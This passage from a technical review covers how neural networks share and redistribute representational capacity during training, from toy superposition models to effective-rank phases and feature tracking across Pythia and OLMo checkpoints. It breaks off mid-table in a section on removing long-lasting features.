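ReLU lets features share a dimension. Suppose two features share one, with $W_1 = 1$, $W_2 = -1$ and no biases. If the first feature is 0.8 and the second is absent, *h* is 0.8. ReLU then turns the outputs 0.8 and −0.8 into 0.8 and 0, which is correct. If the second feature is also present, with the value 0.5, *h* is 0.3 and the network outputs 0.3 and 0, which are both wrong. Sharing therefore causes errors only when the two features occur together, which is rare for sparse features. Without ReLU, the network never benefits from representing more features than it has dimensions.

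Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two dimensions on five features of different importance. On dense data, the network represents only the two most important features, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity, it represents four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five in a pentagon. These are separate networks trained on different data, so they don't show that a single network moves through these arrangements during training.

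### How much of a dimension each feature has

Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of feature *i* as

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ rescaled to length 1. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature. The denominator adds up how far all the features, including *i* itself, extend along its direction. A feature with a dimension to itself scores 1, and each feature in an opposite pair scores 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. This is the same quantity that Scherlis and colleagues call capacity.

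If *n* vectors of equal length are evenly spaced in a plane (for *n* of at least 3), the squared cosines of the angles between any one vector and all *n*, including itself, add up to *n*/2. Each feature therefore has 2/*n* of a dimension. Going from a square to a pentagon cuts this share from 1/2 to 2/5 for each of the original four features. Each loses a tenth of a dimension and the fifth feature gets four tenths, so the total is still 2, and the network has redistributed capacity without copying any information.

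Effective rank would not detect this change. If the features are equally common, the activations vary equally in both directions of the plane, so the effective rank is 2 for both the square and the pentagon. Top-*k* energy would not detect it either, because the hidden layer has no special axes. Detecting the sharing requires knowing the directions of the features.

In larger networks, the features' shares also cluster at particular values. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, these values included 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8. Each corresponds to a regular arrangement of a few features. For example, four features at the corners of a tetrahedron have 3/4 of a dimension each. The features split into small groups like this, and the groups are at right angles to each other, so features in different groups don't interfere.

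### Shares jump during training

Elhage and colleagues looked only briefly at training. They tracked each feature's share of a dimension in a large toy network whose features all ended up in opposite pairs. Some shares jumped from one value to another rather than changing gradually, and some features swapped places. The loss dropped suddenly at the same moments, very slightly at the first jump and more at the second. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger networks are made up of many small jumps.

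In another experiment, a network with three dimensions learned two groups of three features. The features in each group always occurred together. The loss fell in distinct stages, each with a simple geometric change. The network first learned a linear approximation and later arranged the features in an octahedron, with each feature opposite one from the other group.

### Moving from one polygon to another

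Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, identified the plateaus between such drops. They simplified the data so that every input contains exactly one feature, which let them write an exact formula for the loss and look for its critical points, where the slope is zero. For six features in two dimensions, they catalogued 18 families of critical points, all based on squares, pentagons and hexagons.

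The formula also gives the error on each feature separately. The table shows this error as a percentage of the error from always outputting zero for that feature.

| Arrangement | Share of each represented feature | Error on each represented feature | Total loss | Local learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1/2 | 0% | 0.104 | about 5 |
| Pentagon | 2/5 | 5% | 0.069 | 7 |
| Hexagon | 1/3 | 14% | 0.048 | 8.5 |

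(In this version of the square, the network always outputs the average value of one of the two missing features, which reduces the error on it to 88%.)

When the square becomes a pentagon, the error on the four original features rises from 0% to 5%, while the error on the fifth falls from 88% to 5%. The total loss drops by about a third. The network has added new information by representing the old features slightly less accurately.

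To observe such changes, Chen, Lau and colleagues trained networks from 30 random seeds, starting each near a square with a little noise added. They chose this starting point because it made transitions easier to see, so the experiments don't show how a square forms. In one typical run, the loss had three plateaus, on which the network represented three, four and then five features. Most of the 30 runs had no transition, and only four of the plotted runs reached a pentagon. Training never went from a pentagon to a hexagon, even though the hexagon has a lower loss. Elhage and colleagues likewise found that gradient descent has trouble moving between arrangements.

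### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how complex a solution is by how precisely the weights must be set to achieve it. As ε approaches zero, the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most ε higher than the solution's shrinks roughly in proportion to $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$. If the loss curves upwards in *d* directions and is flat in the others, λ is *d*/2.

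The toy network has 12 weights and 6 biases, so it can change in 18 directions. At the hexagon, the only change that leaves the loss the same is rotating the whole figure. The other 17 directions affect the loss, and λ is half that number, 8.5. At the pentagon, the network can also change the vector and bias of the unused sixth feature, within limits, without affecting the loss. That adds three free directions and leaves 14 that affect the loss, so λ is 7.

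In the training runs, the loss fell at each transition while the estimated coefficient rose. The estimates are less reliable for some squares, where they were negative even though the true value cannot be, but their order was still correct. Because the coefficient changed at the same time as the loss, it gave no obvious advance warning of the transitions in these runs.

Chen, Lau and colleagues also used the coefficient to predict which polygon fits a given amount of data best. Bayesian learning assigns a probability to every weight setting instead of following one network through training. With *N* training examples, it favours the arrangement with the lowest value of

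$$N L + \lambda \ln N + c,$$

where *c* depends mainly on the size of the weights. With little data, the lower complexity of the pentagon outweighs its higher loss. With more data, the loss matters more and the hexagon wins. Using the exact values for both polygons, the formula puts the switch at 601 examples, and in simulations it occurred between 600 and 700.

The match is impressive, but it concerns the amount of data, not training time. Chen, Lau and colleagues suggest that every transition during training has a Bayesian counterpart. The reverse does not hold in their experiments, where the switch from pentagon to hexagon happened only in the Bayesian simulations.

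### From partial to full representation

Width also affects how many features a network represents. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the toy model on 10,000 equally common features, with an average of 50 present in each input. They measured the number of represented features as the participation ratio of the squared vector lengths.

In narrow networks, some features had vectors of substantial length and the rest had vectors close to zero, even though all the features had the same statistics. As the width increased, more features had vectors of substantial length, until the network represented every feature. Superposition occurred at every width.

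The transition comes from weighing two kinds of error. Leaving out a feature costs the same at any width. Representing it causes interference, which decreases with width and increases with the number of features present at once. If *E* is the average number present, the two costs balance at a critical width of roughly

$$m^* \sim E \ln\frac{n}{E}.$$

Doubling *E* from 50 to 100, for example, raises the critical width by a factor of about 1.7. Making the network wider barely reduces the loss when the width is well below this critical value, but the loss is inversely proportional to the width well above it. If some features are more common than others, the network represents the more common ones first and gives them more of the available space.

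All of these comparisons are between finished networks, each trained for 30,000 steps. A narrow trained network is not an early checkpoint of a wide one, so increasing width is not equivalent to increasing training time. Guo and colleagues don't report whether a single wide network starts with a partial representation and fills it in later.

### How superposition changes the speed of learning

*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) follows networks over the course of training. The networks learn to multiply each of 1,024 features by a fixed number. Feature *i* appears with frequency proportional to $i^{-a}$, and its multiplier is $i^{-b}$, so features with larger *i* are rarer and usually matter less.

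If the network has a dimension for every feature, it learns the common features first and the rare ones much later. In the middle of training, the loss falls in proportion to $t^{-\alpha}$, where *t* is training time and

$$\alpha = \frac{a + 2b - 1}{a}.$$

For *a* = 1.1 and *b* = 0, α is only 0.09, so training ten times longer reduces the loss by about 19%.

When the network had fewer dimensions than features, α was close to 1 for all the frequencies, multipliers and widths that Chen, Chen and colleagues tried. Training ten times longer reduces the loss by about 90%, until the network approaches the limit set by its width. The features also improve together instead of one after another. After 1,000 units of training time, the network without superposition had learned only about 400 features, while the one with superposition was learning all 1,024.

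Even if the exponent is universal, superposition doesn't always speed up training. When *b* is 0.5, the highest value tested, the formula gives α = 1 without superposition too. The networks being compared also differ in more than width, because only those with superposition have biases and a ReLU. Chen, Chen and colleagues use a linear analysis to suggest why the features are learned at similar rates, but they stress that it doesn't explain an exponent of 1, which appears only with the ReLU and biases.

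In these networks, a fixed random matrix assigns a direction to every feature before training starts. Training changes only what the network does with the compressed input, so it doesn't redistribute capacity among the features. Because the features overlap throughout training, the experiment shows how superposition affects learning but not how superposition develops.

### Building up directions while learning several tasks

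In the toy models, features share dimensions of a hidden layer. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (Xu, 2026) studies a different kind of sharing, in which several tasks use the same few directions of weight change. Xu trained two-layer transformers to add and multiply modulo 97 at the same time, and in some runs also to calculate *x*² + *y*². With weight decay, the networks grokked all the tasks, usually in the same order. In one three-task run, test accuracy reached 90% on multiplication at step 17,900, on the sum of squares at step 24,800 and on addition at step 30,500.

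At each checkpoint, Xu recorded how far the attention weights had moved from their initial values, then looked for the main directions of this movement. Early in training, the first direction accounted for about 80% of the movement. By the end, its share had fallen to between 50% and 60%. In networks that learned a single task, this share rose instead.

This looks like a representation that starts in one direction and spreads to others, but the early figure is weak evidence of concentration. Measured the same way, a random walk in a space with very many dimensions would also have about 81% of its movement along its first direction. The later fall is more informative because the share drops below that level.

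Xu tested how many directions the finished network needs by rebuilding it from its initial weights plus only the few largest directions of change across all the weights. Accuracy stayed near chance until the rebuilt network included enough directions, typically between four and eight, and then jumped to nearly perfect. The first direction accounted for most of the change, but a network rebuilt with it alone could not solve the test examples.

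In Xu's account, the network first memorises along one direction, then other directions gradually become active, and it generalises once it has enough of them. This is plausible, but Xu found how many are enough by rebuilding the finished network, which does not show how many were in place just before each task grokked. At most weight decay settings, networks with three tasks needed fewer directions than networks with two, so the number needed doesn't simply grow with the number of tasks.

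If the three stages are right, the network is mostly adding something new, since it needs the later directions for unseen examples. A change along a small number of directions can still involve much of the network. When Xu kept only the larger half of the individual weight changes, accuracy fell to chance. Xu distinguishes this sharing of weight directions from superposition in activations, and a network could have either without the other.

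### How far the toy results carry over

Feature dimensionality is easy to calculate in a toy model because every feature is known. In a real network, such as a language model, researchers have to estimate the features first, usually with a sparse autoencoder. They can miss a feature or list one twice, and either error changes the calculated dimensionality. If they missed one of the five features in a pentagon, its two neighbours would appear to have 0.42 of a dimension each and the other two 0.54, although the true share is 0.40. Finding the fifth feature at a later checkpoint would then look like a redistribution of capacity. Listing one feature of a square twice would cut its apparent share from 1/2 to 1/3.

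The sudden steps may not carry over to larger networks either. When a fifth feature joins four others in a plane, each of the four loses a fifth of its capacity. In a network with 1,000 dimensions and 5,000 equal features, one more feature would lower the average share from 0.2 to 0.19996 of a dimension. The loss curve could look smooth whether features arrive one at a time or all improve together, so we can't use a smooth curve to determine whether Elhage and colleagues are right about hidden jumps. They also think the neat geometry is at least partly peculiar to the toy model.

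The toy features are mostly independent and equally important, and the networks only have to reproduce them or multiply them by fixed numbers. Real features often occur together, which changes how networks arrange them. Elhage and colleagues found that toy networks tend to put features that occur together at right angles. When there is too little room, the network may merge two of them into a single direction. These features could later separate if training made more room. The number of features would then rise, even though no new feature had come from outside the merged pair.

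The best support from language models comes from comparing models of different widths. Guo and colleagues cite work on open language models in which the loss is inversely proportional to width, as it is in toy networks that represent every feature. They also cite an experiment with small models trained to imitate a larger one. Below a critical width that follows the same formula, the small models' loss levelled off, which the experimenters attributed to discarded features. These comparisons don't show whether a single language model shifts capacity from old features to new ones as it trains.

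## Language model pretraining: the number of directions in use falls, rises and falls again

Researchers can measure how many directions a language model's activations use without a complete list of its features. Li and colleagues did this throughout pretraining and found that the number fell, rose and fell again, while the loss declined almost steadily. Only the rise resembles a representation spreading out.

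### Models and measurements

Li and colleagues used two families of models whose developers published checkpoints from training. The Pythia models in the study have between 160 million and 12 billion parameters, and all trained on the same text in the same order. The two OLMo-2 models have 1 and 7 billion parameters and trained on about 4 trillion tokens.

At each checkpoint, the researchers ran the model on 15,000 sequences of web text, each up to 512 tokens long. They recorded the last layer's activation vector at the last token of each sequence. The model predicts the next token from this vector, which can contain information from the whole sequence.

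They calculated the entropy-based effective rank of these vectors and how quickly the variance declines from the strongest direction to the weakest. The variance along the *i*-th strongest direction was roughly proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, so a larger α means the variance is concentrated in fewer directions. For example, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first if α is 1, and a hundredth if α is 2. Both measures showed the same phases, which also appeared in intermediate layers and with other texts, sample sizes and sequence lengths.

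### Collapse, expansion and compression

The first phase is a short, rapid collapse onto a few dominant directions, which happens while the learning rate rises to its maximum. The model's writing is very repetitive at this point. After 1,000 steps, OLMo-2-7B continued one prompt with "The sky was a dark, dark, dark" and kept repeating the last word. After 920,000 steps, it wrote mostly coherent paragraphs.

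Effective rank then grows two- to threefold. Li and colleagues studied what a model learns during this expansion by comparing its predictions with those of the ∞-gram, a simple statistical model. The ∞-gram finds the longest stretch of text immediately before the next token that also occurs in the training data, and counts what followed it there. On TriviaQA questions, this stretch was at most five tokens long in 89% of cases, so the ∞-gram mostly captures short phrases.

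The memorization score is the rank correlation between the probabilities that the two models assign to the answers. In Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, the score rose during the expansion and peaked towards its end.

In the third phase, compression, effective rank falls again and the memorization score levels off or drops slightly. Accuracy on TriviaQA jumped at about the time the memorization score levelled off, and most of its improvement came during compression. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both expansion and compression.

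Li and colleagues suggest that TriviaQA requires a model to combine information from a long context, which it learns to do mainly during compression. This is plausible, but answering a trivia question also requires knowing the fact, so the jump could come from learning rarer facts. The format of the tests may also matter, because a model can improve gradually on SciQ by ruling out wrong options but has to produce the answer itself on TriviaQA.

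Across checkpoints, SciQ accuracy was negatively correlated with effective rank, with coefficients between −0.64 and −0.89 in the larger Pythia models and −0.62 in OLMo-2-1B. These correlations are weak evidence of a connection, because any two quantities that change steadily during training will be correlated. Accuracy also rises during the expansion, when effective rank is rising, so the sign of the correlation depends partly on how many checkpoints come from each phase. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are mainly correlational.

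### How skewed frequencies could produce the phases

Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a much simpler model. This model turns each input *x* into a vector θ*x* with *d* dimensions, and a matrix *W* turns this vector into a score for each of *n* possible tokens. Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gives the right token a low probability. All three phases appear if some tokens are much more common than others and *d* is smaller than *n*. Language models meet both conditions, because a few words make up much of any text and the vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions.

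First, the vectors for frequent tokens move apart, and the main directions of θ and *W* line up. (The one-layer attention model also starts with frequent tokens, while its embeddings condense onto one line.) The simple model then becomes more confident about the frequent tokens, and its effective rank rises. Finally, the rare tokens move apart too, but they can't each have a new dimension, so they reuse existing ones. The strongest direction grows fastest, and effective rank falls.

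In control experiments, Li and colleagues found that the compression disappeared when all tokens were equally common or when the model had enough dimensions. With a squared-error loss instead of cross-entropy, effective rank rose and then levelled off.

They also prove that, from suitable initial weights, the strength $\sigma_i$ of direction *i* changes according to

$$\frac{d\sigma_i}{dt} = g_i\,\sigma_i,$$

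where $g_i$ measures how well the direction matches the model's remaining errors. They conclude that strong directions are more likely to take up new information.

Under this equation, compression requires $g_i$ to be larger for stronger directions. Suppose two directions have strengths 2 and 1 and the same $g_i$. By the time the first reaches 4, the second has reached 2, so their shares of the variance and the effective rank are unchanged. In the simulation, $g_i$ is larger for stronger directions, but the theorem doesn't show why.

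### Removing the strongest directions

To find where a model's activations hold useful information, Li and colleagues removed the directions with the most variance and tested the model on SciQ. They also tested it with only those directions kept. The table shows accuracy for four of the six models. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Unchanged | Top 10 removed | Only top 10 kept | Top 50 removed | Only top 50 kept |
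|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 22.5% | 83.5% | 31.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 89.3% | 20.2% | 90.6% | 32.7% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 95.3% | 94.3% | 19.9% | 95.4% | 32.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 97.0% | 96.6% | 15.5% | 97.0% | 30.8% |

The 50 strongest directions are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for answering these questions. Li and colleagues conclude that the information is distributed across the whole spectrum. It could instead be in a limited group of weaker directions, such as the next few hundred, and removing different groups in turn would show which is true. Li and colleagues give one result per model, so the test can't show whether the information was more concentrated earlier in training. Repeating it at checkpoints from each phase would directly test for redistribution.

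The result also complicates the interpretation of effective rank, which gives the most weight to the directions with the most variance. The model apparently doesn't need those directions, at least on SciQ. If 100 directions each have a variance of 1, the effective rank is 100. If ten of them grow to a variance of 10 and the other 90 stay the same, it drops to about 57. A model could therefore undergo "compression" without losing anything from the directions it needs.

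### Is the learning rate responsible?

The collapse coincides with the rise in the learning rate, so the training schedule might cause it. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) compared two starting points, random weights and the weights of a language model, when training a transformer with 0.6 billion parameters to forecast time series. The learning rate rose at the start of training in both cases.

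When training started from random weights, the average effective rank across layers fell from about 440 to about 10 within 500 steps. Roger and colleagues report that it then expanded, as in the second phase of language model pretraining. When training started from the language model's weights, effective rank declined gradually from about 50 to about 27, so a rising learning rate is not enough to cause a sudden collapse. Starting from random weights seems to matter more, since random activations spread over many directions that training has not yet shaped. These runs used only one architecture, and none kept the learning rate constant.

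The learning rate could also contribute to the final compression, because it usually declines over most of pretraining. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained 108 small models with different settings. The output matrix kept a higher effective rank when the learning rate declined only to 10% of its peak than when it declined to 1% or zero.

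However, this is the rank of a weight matrix. The effective rank of the last-layer activations, which is closer to what Li and colleagues measured, varied much less with the training settings. Kulkarni and colleagues mainly compared finished models, so their results don't show whether each model went through the three phases. (They also describe the finding of Li and colleagues the wrong way round, linking low effective rank to memorization and high effective rank to generalization.)

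Compression may not be the last phase. Li and colleagues note that OLMo-2-7B seems to go through further expansion and compression late in pretraining. In a fine-tuning experiment with checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, they found that longer pretraining was associated with higher effective rank.

### Similar phases in other experiments

Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, found the expansion and compression in a 254-million-parameter model. They trained it on about 100 billion tokens of text, starting either from random weights or after a first stage on artificial data, which in one version consisted of formal logic derivations. Effective rank rose early in language training and later fell, but the timing and size of the changes differed between layers.

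The logic-trained model had the lowest effective rank during compression. It also had the highest final accuracy on 17 simple language tasks, 87.4% compared with 77.3% for the model that started from random weights. This comparison uses only one full training run per condition. Cheng and colleagues do not report an initial collapse, but they saved checkpoints only every 2,000 steps, so they would have missed a collapse as short as the one in the time-series model.

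Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, calculated the participation ratio of all of Pythia-1.4B's token vectors within each of 96 long documents, rather than comparing the last tokens of many texts. They report that the ratio's course over training resembles the early fall and rise in effective rank. Between steps 256 and 512, most of the model's deeper layers also moved abruptly into the range of values typical of trained models. The early fall and rise therefore doesn't depend on using only last tokens.

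A model's effective rank can fall while the model gets worse. When Roger and colleagues fine-tuned their language model on time series, the effective rank of its activations on ordinary text fell from about 165 to 25, and the model became much worse at predicting text. Kulkarni and colleagues found that the loss of Pythia-14M worsened late in training as the effective rank of its output matrix dropped sharply. One of their own models of the same size also had a low-rank output matrix, but its loss didn't worsen in this way.

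Li and colleagues followed an 8-billion-parameter model through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Effective rank fell. The model solved more competition mathematics problems than before when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer than before when it had 256, probably because its answers had become less varied.

### New features or a change in old ones

The expansion coincides with the model learning short word sequences, which suggests that it is adding features. But old features can disappear at the same time. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes crosscoders trained on the output matrices of Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B at many checkpoints. Some features were strongest in the first 128 steps and faded mainly between steps 512 and 1,600. Others lasted throughout training or emerged late. Effective rank can't distinguish this turnover from simple addition, because it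 measures only how many directions are in use.

Few features in OLMo-2-7B peaked early and then faded. This may be because its checkpoints before step 150 are missing. When the researchers left out Pythia-1B's checkpoints before step 256, its early-fading features no longer stood out. Missing checkpoints could also hide part of the initial collapse in OLMo models.

A model may also start to use more directions without representing more independent properties. A spiral staircase extends in three directions, but one number gives a climber's position on it. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024) measures both kinds of dimension in three Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The number of linear directions was proportional to the model's width, while the nonlinear dimension (one, for the staircase) was far smaller and barely depended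 on width. The nonlinear dimension changed abruptly around step 1,000 in all three, as they became able to process syntax and meaning. Part of the expansion could therefore come from models spreading the same information across more directions.

### The older claim that networks fit and then compress

The idea that networks first expand and then compress their representations is older than these measurements. It comes from the information bottleneck theory of deep learning, which describes a representation *Z* by how much information it carries about the input *X* and about the desired output *Y*. A good representation keeps what helps to predict *Y* and discards the rest, so it makes

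$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Y;Z)$$

as small as possible, where *I* is mutual information and β sets how much prediction matters relative to compression.

In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that small networks train in two phases. During fitting, *I*(*Y*; *Z*) rises as the network learns the task. During compression, *I*(*X*; *Z*) falls as the network discards irrelevant details. They thought this compression was why networks generalise. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) summarises two objections from 2019. Saxe and colleagues argued that the compression phase can depend on the network's activation function, and Goldfeld and colleagues argued that networks can generalise without that phase.

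The first objection concerns how researchers estimate mutual information. They often round activations into bins, because exact activations usually identify the input completely. Suppose a neuron uses tanh, which never exceeds 1, and receives 0.5 for one input and 1 for another. Its activations are 0.46 and 0.76, which fall into different bins if each bin is 0.1 wide. If training makes the weights four times as large, the neuron receives 2 and 4, and its activations are 0.96 and 0.999. These fall into the same bin, so the estimated information drops. With ReLU, the same change would move the activations from 0.5 and 1 to 2 and 4, which are further apart.

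Conklin and colleagues tested the theory on OLMo-2 models. They rescaled every activation vector to length 1 and assigned it to a set of random reference directions, with more weight on the nearest ones. They estimated the information from how evenly the vectors were distributed over these directions. In the models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, information about the output increased first. Then, at about the time the loss began to level off, information about the input started a slow decline that lasted for most of pretraining.

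The model with 1 billion parameters went through the first phase but did not compress successfully. Its representations oscillated and slowly drifted away from the theoretical optimum. Li and colleagues, by contrast, report a compression phase even in smaller models.

The results of the two studies can differ because the studies measure different things. If a thousand tokens lie at a thousand different points on one line, the effective rank is 1, but the position still identifies the token exactly. So effective rank can fall without any loss of information about the input, and it can also stay the same while information is lost.

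In their main measurements, Conklin and colleagues also defined "input" narrowly, as the current token or a short sequence of up to four tokens, because whole contexts rarely repeat. A vector that holds less information about the current token may hold more about the earlier text. Among 47 finished models, those in which a smaller share of the information was about single tokens and a larger share was about short sequences tended to do better on benchmarks.

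The two-phase description therefore fits some large language models, but it is still unclear whether it holds in general. The objection about tanh probably does not apply directly to these models, because their activations have no fixed upper limit. However, the estimates still depend on a softer form of binning, so they partly measure how vectors cluster. The claim that compression causes generalization has less support. Across the 47 models, the ratio of output information to input information correlated with benchmark performance at 0.52, but the models also differed in size, data and training method. Nobody has yet prevented a language model from compressing and checked whether it generalizes worse.

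## Language model pretraining: following individual features from checkpoint to checkpoint

Effective rank can't show which features a language model gains or loses, so researchers have also tried to follow individual features through training. Some train one crosscoder on many checkpoints, and others train a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint and then match the features.

### One shared list or many separate ones

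A crosscoder takes the activations that the same input produces at every checkpoint and summarises them in one list of feature strengths. It then rebuilds each checkpoint's activations from that list. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, use the equations

$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t E_t\,a_t(x) + b\Big), \qquad \hat a_t(x) = D_t\,f(x) + c_t .$$

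Here $a_t(x)$ is the activation vector at checkpoint *t* for input *x*, $\hat a_t(x)$ is its reconstruction, and $f(x)$ is the shared list. Each checkpoint has its own encoder matrix $E_t$ and decoder matrix $D_t$. The vectors *b* and $c_t$ are learned constants, and σ sets weak values to zero. Column *i* of $D_t$, written $d_{t,i}$, is the direction of feature *i* at checkpoint *t*. Training lowers

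$$\sum_t \lVert a_t(x) - \hat a_t(x)\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_t \sum_i \Omega\big(f_i(x)\,\lVert d_{t,i}\rVert\big),$$

where Ω is a penalty that discourages the crosscoder from using many features at once.

The length of $d_{t,i}$, called the decoder norm, shows how strongly the feature is present at checkpoint *t*. Suppose a feature for the word "jump" has a strength of 0.5 on some input, and its decoder norm is 0 at step 100 and 2 at step 10,000. The feature adds nothing to the reconstruction at step 100 and a vector of length 1 to the reconstruction at step 10,000. A larger norm at step 100 would add something that the model's activations don't contain and raise the penalty, so training shrinks the norm.

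To check this interpretation, Ge and colleagues trained linear probes to predict from each checkpoint's activations whether a feature was active. The probes made larger errors where the decoder norm was smaller, with an average correlation of −0.87 between the two.

A crosscoder processes the activations from all its checkpoints together, which takes a lot of memory. Researchers can instead train separate autoencoders one checkpoint at a time, but *Learning to Read Out* warns that matching features between them is error-prone, because dictionaries trained from different random seeds learn partly different features. A feature with no match in another checkpoint's dictionary may therefore still exist in the model at that checkpoint.

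### Most features start to form near step 1,000

Ge and colleagues followed the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B through 32 checkpoints, 20 of them from before step 10,000 and the last from step 143,000. Their largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M had 98,304 features, and the one for Pythia-6.9B had 32,768.

Some features already existed in the untrained network, where they responded to specific tokens. Their decoder norms dropped suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then slowly declined. Most other features began to form around step 1,000, some abruptly and others gradually.

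Most of these emergent features then lasted, with a decoder norm above 0.3 at more than 60% of the checkpoints. That is close to the maximum for a feature that forms at step 1,000, because only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%) come from that step or later.

The features' directions also changed drastically around step 1,000, and the new directions were nearly at right angles to the old ones. Two random directions in a space with 768 dimensions, like the one in Pythia-160M, are almost always nearly at right angles, so a feature's earlier direction is little help in predicting its later one. The statistics cover emergent features, which are weak before step 1,000, so many of them may not have existed before then. After that step, the directions rotated more slowly, and the final ones still resembled those from just after it.

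According to *Learning to Read Out*, the output matrix also reorganises most at about this time in three Pythia models, and within the first few percent of training in OLMo-2-7B, so an early turning point is probably not unique to Pythia.

Features that peaked later tended to be more complex. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme), and the ratings correlated with peak time at 0.31. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token mostly arose between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a sequence from earlier in the text, mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

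### From token statistics to features

The loss falls quickly before most features form. Ge and colleagues explain this by showing that the model first learns how often each token occurs and how often one token follows another. They compared the model's predictions with both sets of frequencies in a sample of 10 million tokens, and the differences shrank rapidly early in training. Over the same period, the loss approached the lowest value that a model could reach from these frequencies alone. Ge and colleagues call this period the statistical learning phase, and the later period, when most features form, the feature learning phase.

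Ge and colleagues also added up the features' dimensionality, the share of a dimension that each feature has to itself, using the decoder vectors as the feature directions. Around the turning point, the total shrank and then grew. In Pythia-160M it eventually reached about 70% of the available dimensions (roughly 540 of 768). In Pythia-6.9B the total also shrank and then grew, but it remained a smaller proportion of the available dimensions. They attribute this to the smaller dictionary relative to the model's width (8 features per dimension instead of 128).

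They suggest that the features present at initialization are compressed to make room for new ones, which would be redistribution by sharing. But sharing can leave the total unchanged, as when a square of features becomes a pentagon in a toy model. A total that shrinks and then grows shows only that the crosscoder's features together fill less and then more of the space. Showing that the old features lost room would require adding up their shares separately from those of the new features.

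Ge and colleagues also compare their two phases to the fitting and compression phases of information bottleneck theory. The comparison is loose, because they did not estimate mutual information, and the total dimensionality contracts first and expands later.

### About 50 features that last

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate autoencoders on seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, using four layers from each model. To match features between consecutive checkpoints, they measured how strongly each feature responded to the same 20,000 tokens. They paired features one to one to maximize the total correlation, and kept pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5.

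Only 51 features in the smaller model and 49 in the larger one were stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. Stecher and colleagues call them the carrier scaffold. Of these, 37 in the smaller model and 29 in the larger one were already present at step 1,000, and about a third were weakly active before training began.

The selection rule favours early features, because those that appear after step 40,000 can't qualify. When Stecher and colleagues required a feature to be stable in all six checkpoints, 37 remained in the smaller model, all dating from step 1,000. The stricter rule guarantees that date, because step 1,000 is one of the six checkpoints, yet they present the result as stronger evidence that the scaffold forms early.

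They report that features appeared, disappeared and reorganised about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. The ratio changes with the counting method. When each new feature is weighted by the number of tokens it responds to, the rate of new features per step was about 75 times higher in the first 1,000 steps than in the next 9,000 in the smaller model, and 44 times higher in the larger one. The first interval compares a random network with a partly trained one, so many features are bound to lack a match. Some later intervals are 40,000 steps long, and the method misses any feature that appears and disappears within one. Early turnover is surely faster, but these measurement problems may exaggerate the difference.

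Most features were less durable. Of the features the smaller model had at step 1,000, 43% of the quarter with the most varied firing patterns survived to the end, but only 0.6% of the quarter with the least varied did. This seems to conflict with Ge and colleagues, who found that most features persist, but differences in method probably explain much of the gap. Stecher and colleagues trained each autoencoder on about 256,000 activation vectors, which is few for a dictionary of some 49,000 entries, and narrow features would be the hardest to learn consistently. Ge and colleagues used 800 million tokens, and a single entry in their crosscoder can cover many checkpoints.

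### What it means to join the scaffold

By the end of training, 64% of active features in the smaller model were joined to the scaffold, meaning that a chain of links led to them from a lasting feature. Stecher and colleagues identified these links by comparing the tokens that activate each feature. They linked a broad feature to a narrower one in a later layer if the broad feature was also active on a large enough share of the narrower one's tokens. The two also had to occur together more often than chance would predict, and the link had to appear in at least 80% of random resamples of the data.

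| Training step (Pythia-160M) | Active features | Joined features | Joined share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,198 | 987 | 31% |
| 10,000 | 3,606 | 1,202 | 33% |
| 80,000 | 3,115 | 1,396 | 45% |
| 120,000 | 2,295 | 1,415 | 62% |
| 143,000 | 2,408 | 1,535 | 64% |

Half of the increase in the share of joined features came between steps 80,000 and 120,000, when their number rose by only 19. The share jumped because the last layer's activations collapsed onto a few directions, and its number of active features fell from 612 to 39. In Pythia-410M, whose last layer did not collapse, the joined share still rose from 23% to 53%, so the growth isn't just due to the smaller total.

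The links show that features are active in the same places. They would look the same if the later features had formed independently, so a link does not mean that a later feature took over part of an earlier one's function. In 99.6% of the links among lasting features, the two features shared fewer than half of their eight most typical tokens. For example, one lasting feature responds to words that open a sentence, such as "If" and "However", but is linked to features for hashtags and for text between slashes.

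### Removing the lasting features

Stecher and colleagues tested whether the model depends on the lasting features by replacing each one with its average value, in all four layers at once, and measuring the rise in loss in natural-log units. They did the same with similar numbers of broad but less persistent features and of narrow features.

| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
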